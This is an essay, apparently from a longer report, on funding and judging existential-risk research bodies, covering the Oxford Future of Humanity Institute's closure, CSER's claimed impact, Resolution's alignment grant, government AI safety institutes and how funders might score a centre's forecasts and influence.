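The Oxford institute raised a little over £4 million in its first decade. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history, and the institute's staff grew to about 40. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. Sandberg says much of the money remained unspent because of this hiring freeze and an earlier shortage of faculty administrators to handle the hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

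Sandberg calls this a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One small grant took 308 emails to reach the institute's account, after both the funder and the university had approved it. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, describes faults on both sides. The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that might improve the world. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked there before he ran CSER, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's ideas but said Bostrom delegated badly and neglected relations with the university. Sandberg also admits that the institute put too little effort into university politics.

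The director's reputation became a further problem. In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology together with a racist email he had written in 1996, because a critic was about to release the email. The university suspended him while it investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere. According to Bostrom, the university said that the email was unrelated to the closure. Some critics objected to the institute's whole outlook. One of them, the philosopher Émile Torres, is the source of the phrase quoted in the headline of Cherwell's *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*.

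Oxford has said very little about its reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed. A spokesperson quoted in the Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* said only that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research. The effects of the dispute are clearer. Ough reports that in 2020 a donor offered to fund medium-range COVID-19 forecasts worldwide, but the university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept, and the project never expanded. The institute's AI governance team, its largest, left Oxford in 2021 and did well on its own.

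Money was not the main constraint in the last years. Before giving a university centre a large grant, a funder should get the university to agree in writing on who can approve hiring and spending, and how quickly.

CSER has survived, with funding from several sources. The Future of Life Institute's grant summary *University of Cambridge* (2023) describes a $1 million award and says that the institute's support had paid for a five-year director's post, which Matthew Connelly took up in July 2023. The political scientist S. M. Amadae, who studies nuclear war, became director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's profile *Sonja Amadae*. The directorship evidently changed hands less than two years after Connelly started, despite the five-year funding.

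CSER also planned to admit the first students to a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience in October 2025. A degree can bring in fees that no donor controls, and it trains people who will later work elsewhere, but it takes up researchers' time. Public money can also draw staff into work outside the centre's main subject. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) advertised a temporary job at CSER on a government-funded programme that helps civil servants find and use research. The programme may be worthwhile, but it is not mainly about existential risk. The Oxford institute had the same difficulty in its early years.

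### An independent non-profit

Resolution is a non-profit founded in June 2026 to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In July it announced a $160 million grant, as Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160M commitment* (2026) reported. The grant, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is more than three times the example centre's budget.

Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Unlike most university departments, Resolution can pay salaries well above academic levels and buy large amounts of computing power, which it wants for AI systems that do part of the theoretical work.

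Its funder, Coefficient Giving, is in a hurry because it thinks AI that transforms the world may arrive within a few years. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that the funder committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

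Faster decisions leave fewer chances to notice a mistake. Suppose six more months of review would reveal a fatal flaw in one proposal in ten. If each grant is $160 million, the review would save an average of $16 million per grant. But if dangerous AI is three years away, six months is a sixth of the time available, and the delay could easily do more harm than good. If it is thirty years away, the review is probably worth the wait. The right speed depends on when dangerous AI will arrive, and the funder and its critics may disagree about that.

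Resolution also depends on one funder, at least at first. It hopes to find others, and mentions possible new philanthropy from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's public share sale. More donors would make losing one less damaging, but an organisation that checks whether AI is safe would then rely partly on the wealth of people who build it. Having several funders doesn't guarantee independence either. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, a January 2026 announcement by another AI safety non-profit, lists several supporters, with Coefficient Giving first. This arrangement is safer than Resolution's, but the money doesn't come from a completely separate source.

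Resolution's grant includes $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. These conditions limit waste, but they measure the organisation's size rather than its results. Resolution says it may find evidence of why alignment is hard. That evidence would be valuable if it persuaded a company or government to slow down, so the funder should ask now who would act on it.

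### Government bodies

Governments can get information that companies would refuse to give a charity, and can turn a recommendation into a rule. But government bodies have to follow their ministers' priorities. Britain opened an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, when ministers put more emphasis on crime and national security.

The institute also pays for outside research. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million, and AISI later announced the first 60 awards and a total of £27 million. Part of the support comes from OpenAI, whose models the institute tests. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces the company's $7.5 million grant, equivalent to roughly a fifth of the £27 million. The grant is useful to researchers outside OpenAI, provided that the company has no say in who gets the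 money.

The United States gave this work to existing agencies instead of creating a new institute. In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess catastrophic risks over the next 30 years and to repeat the assessment every ten years. The research organisation RAND published the first assessment in October 2024, covering asteroids, volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. The law also calls for a strategy to protect civilians in a catastrophe, which matters more, because an assessment helps protect people only if officials act on it. Ten years is also a long interval for AI, since an assessment made in 2012 would have predated almost every system that people now worry about.

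| Form | What it does well | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| University centre | Explores odd questions, trains students, reaches many disciplines | Slow hiring, conflict with its host, work chosen to suit grants |
| Independent non-profit | Moves quickly, pays well, concentrates on one problem | Depends on a few donors, has weak outside checks |
| Government body | Gets private information, can lead to binding rules | Follows political priorities, finds it hard to criticise ministers |
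| Temporary panel | Gathers the right experts for a narrow question | Disbands before anyone checks what happened |

These forms can work in sequence. A university centre might identify a hazard, a panel might check it, and an agency might then take over. Funders who expect one organisation to do all three will probably be disappointed.

### Learning from a catastrophe that does not happen

Suppose a hazard has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next decade. A good centre would halve that chance, and a useless one would leave it unchanged. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is then 99.5% with the good centre and 99% with the useless one. Someone who began 50% sure that the centre was good should be 50.1% sure after a decade without a catastrophe. Even a catastrophe would lower their confidence only to 33%.

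Earlier steps give much better evidence. Suppose the centre tries to persuade health agencies to adopt a safeguard. The agencies have a 60% chance of adopting it if the centre is good at changing decisions, but only a 10% chance if the centre is useless. If they adopt it, someone who was 50% sure that the centre was good at changing decisions should become 86% sure. Engineers or doctors may be able to test separately whether the safeguard works.

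It helps to sort a centre's achievements into three grades. An output is something the centre produced, such as a paper or a meeting. A changed decision is something another person or body did differently because of the centre's work. Reduced risk means the changed decision made a catastrophe less likely.

### What Cambridge claimed for CSER

Britain periodically assesses its universities' research, and part of their public funding depends on the result. For the 2021 round, the University of Cambridge submitted *Existential Risk*, a case study of CSER's influence. It is the most detailed public account of what the centre achieved in its first eight years, but the university submitted it to win a good grade and had no reason to mention failures.

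In 2018 a paper written with CSER's help recommended an all-party parliamentary group for future generations, and CSER researchers then set one up with members of both houses of Parliament. CSER ran its secretariat for the first year. The group held five events on technological risk and began an inquiry into long-term thinking in policy. Its coordinator says it would not exist without CSER's research, which is easy to believe. But such groups are informal and can't make law, so the group is an output of CSER's work and doesn't show that policy changed.

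The second claim concerns a draft Future Generations Bill. Lord Bird, who led the campaign for it, confirmed that neither the campaign nor the draft would have existed without CSER. The draft is also an output, because a bill creates no duties until Parliament passes it.

The claim about AI is more impressive. In 2018 CSER and the Oxford institute published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which encouraged researchers to be more cautious about publishing their work and suggested that they might sometimes need to assess the risks first. Early in 2019, OpenAI delayed the release of some results "in accordance with the CSER recommendation", and other researchers began to debate the practice. CSER staff then helped the Partnership on AI, an industry coalition, write more detailed advice.

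OpenAI's delay was a real decision, but CSER may deserve only part of the credit. OpenAI employees were among the report's many authors, so the company may already have been inclined to delay. The supporting testimonial comes from the Partnership on AI, not from OpenAI, whose staff would know why they waited. OpenAI released the full model that November, and the case study contains no evidence that the delay prevented any harm.

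| Claim | Evidence offered | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary group | Testimonial from its coordinator | Output |
| Draft bill | Testimonial from Lord Bird | Output |
| Influence on a European Commission paper about AI | A copy of CSER's own advice | Output |
| Finland's government commissioned a report on existential risk | Testimonial from a professor | Changed decision, on a small scale |
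| OpenAI delayed publication | Testimonial from the Partnership on AI | Changed decision, with uncertain credit |
| A papal letter on climate change drew partly on a workshop that Partha Dasgupta helped to organise | The letter itself | Possible changed decision, with uncertain credit |

Nothing in the case study reaches the third grade, partly because the exercise asked for evidence of influence and allowed only 750 words. But half of the case study's 12 items of supporting evidence are testimonials, mostly from people who had worked with CSER and liked the results. Minutes of a meeting at which officials changed their minds would be more useful to a sceptical reader.

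Different institutes' lists of achievements can also overlap. Sandberg's history of the Oxford institute mentions the Finnish report too, and attributes it to a workshop that another group ran with Finland's foreign ministry. The Oxford institute also lists *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* among its key papers. Both institutes contributed, but a donor who added their lists together would overestimate what the two had done.

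### The record on AI

Organised concern about existential risk has had its most visible influence on AI, where its results are also the hardest to judge. In 2012 Price worried that the subject would sound too silly for anyone to investigate. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that mentioned possible catastrophic harm from AI. Britain now has a public institute that tests advanced models. According to Ough, researchers at the Oxford institute were among the first to run experiments on alignment, and one of them, Owain Evans, helped create a test of truthfulness that major developers still use.

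These are changed decisions, and some would probably have come later without the early research. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 frightened many people who had never read a paper on existential risk, so governments might well have set up testing institutes anyway. The early researchers' main contribution may have been to supply people and methods when governments suddenly wanted them.

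Critics make the more serious charge that the people who warned about powerful AI also helped create it. The personal connections are undisputed. Demis Hassabis spoke at the Oxford institute's 2011 conference on machine intelligence, soon after co-founding the AI company DeepMind. Sam Altman called Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk, and Elon Musk praised it publicly. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015. Former OpenAI employees who wanted to give safety more weight founded Anthropic in 2021. CSER's co-founder Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic.

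Safety research has also improved AI products. After a period at the Oxford institute, Jan Leike helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Ough writes that this method now underlies every major language model. It makes models better at following instructions, which is good for safety but also makes them easier to sell.

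Defenders can reply that powerful AI was coming anyway, because much of the progress came from faster chips and large sums from technology companies, neither of which depended on philosophers in Oxford. If so, it was better for people who took the danger seriously to be among the leaders, where they could spend money on safety and press for regulation. Tallinn's investments also gave him a chance to influence the companies from inside.

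But every cautious company can use this reply to justify racing the others. The reply also conflicts with the claim that early warnings changed history. If Bostrom's book was influential enough to deserve credit for government testing, it may also deserve some blame for OpenAI. Anyone who counts only the benefits has to explain why the same people would have founded the same companies without the book.

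The disagreement depends on how much organised concern has reduced the risk from AI and how much it has sped up the arrival of dangerous systems. As a rough calculation, suppose it has removed 10% of the risk, through better methods and government attention, and that each extra year of preparation before those systems arrive would remove 4%. Bringing them forward by two and a half years would then cancel the benefit, while bringing them forward by six months would leave most of it. Nobody knows the real figures, so a confident verdict in either direction is premature.

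The charge does not apply equally to every organisation. DeepMind existed before CSER did, and a paper on how governments should test models is unlikely to make the models more powerful. A funder can therefore ask of each project whether it would help companies build stronger AI and whether they would have done the work themselves. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, but much weaker reasons to look for evidence that they should stop development. A donor who pays for research on following instructions may therefore do little for safety and somewhat speed up development.

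### What to agree before the money is spent

A centre can nearly always find some success to report afterwards, so the funder and the centre should agree at the start how to judge its work. They should name a few decisions the centre hopes to influence, who will make them and by what date. For example, the centre might aim to get two national regulators to require a particular safety test within four years. Someone independent should ask those regulators at the start what they already plan to do, and record their answers. Otherwise, the centre could later take credit for a decision the regulators had already made.

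The centre should also publish forecasts that other people can score. In his interview with the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that hardly any expert expected general AI in less than 20 years. Coefficient Giving now says that many experts think transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. The earlier estimates seem to have been too late, but nobody can score them because they came with no probability and no definition of general AI.

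The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A centre that gives a new rule an 80% chance of passing scores 0.04 if the rule passes and 0.64 if it fails. Anyone can score 0.25 by answering 50% to every question, so if the centre's average on its own subject is worse than that, its experts are either overconfident or badly informed. The forecasts should cover events within a few years, such as a laboratory's next result or a vote in parliament, because a forecast about extinction in 2100 can't be scored in time to help decide whether to renew a grant in 2030.

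Outside reviewers should examine the work every three years or so. Neither the centre nor its largest donor should choose all of them, and at least one reviewer should think the hazard is unlikely. They should see failed projects as well as those in the annual report. They should also speak to the people whose decisions the centre claims to have changed, including some who ignored its advice.

These measures could bring back the caution that Currie complains about. He lists explicit success criteria among the things that make exploratory research hard to fund, and staff who must hit targets will choose easy ones. One solution is to set aside part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for work with no promised result. Reviewers would judge that work by whether its questions were good and its reasoning sound.

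Finally, the agreement should specify when the centre will close. Sandberg warns that organisations can lose their purpose and go on using resources that others need, and he takes some comfort that his own did not last too long. Good reasons to close include convincing evidence against the hazard, another body that does the work better, and two successive reviews that find no changed decision and no promising research. A decade without a disaster should not count for or against closing. If the host blocks hiring for a year, the centre should move or close before its staff gradually leave, as they did in Oxford.

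An institution should also budget for its own closure. The Oxford institute extended the first contracts of only about 30% of the people it hired, which let it take chances on unusual candidates but gave staff little security. The AI researcher Lewis Hammond learned that the institute was closing from an IT worker who came to ask for Hammond's computer back. Currie argues that anyone who experiments with how science works should provide a safety net for the scientists. At a minimum, staff should get several months' notice, and someone should be responsible for preserving their data and passing on unfinished work.
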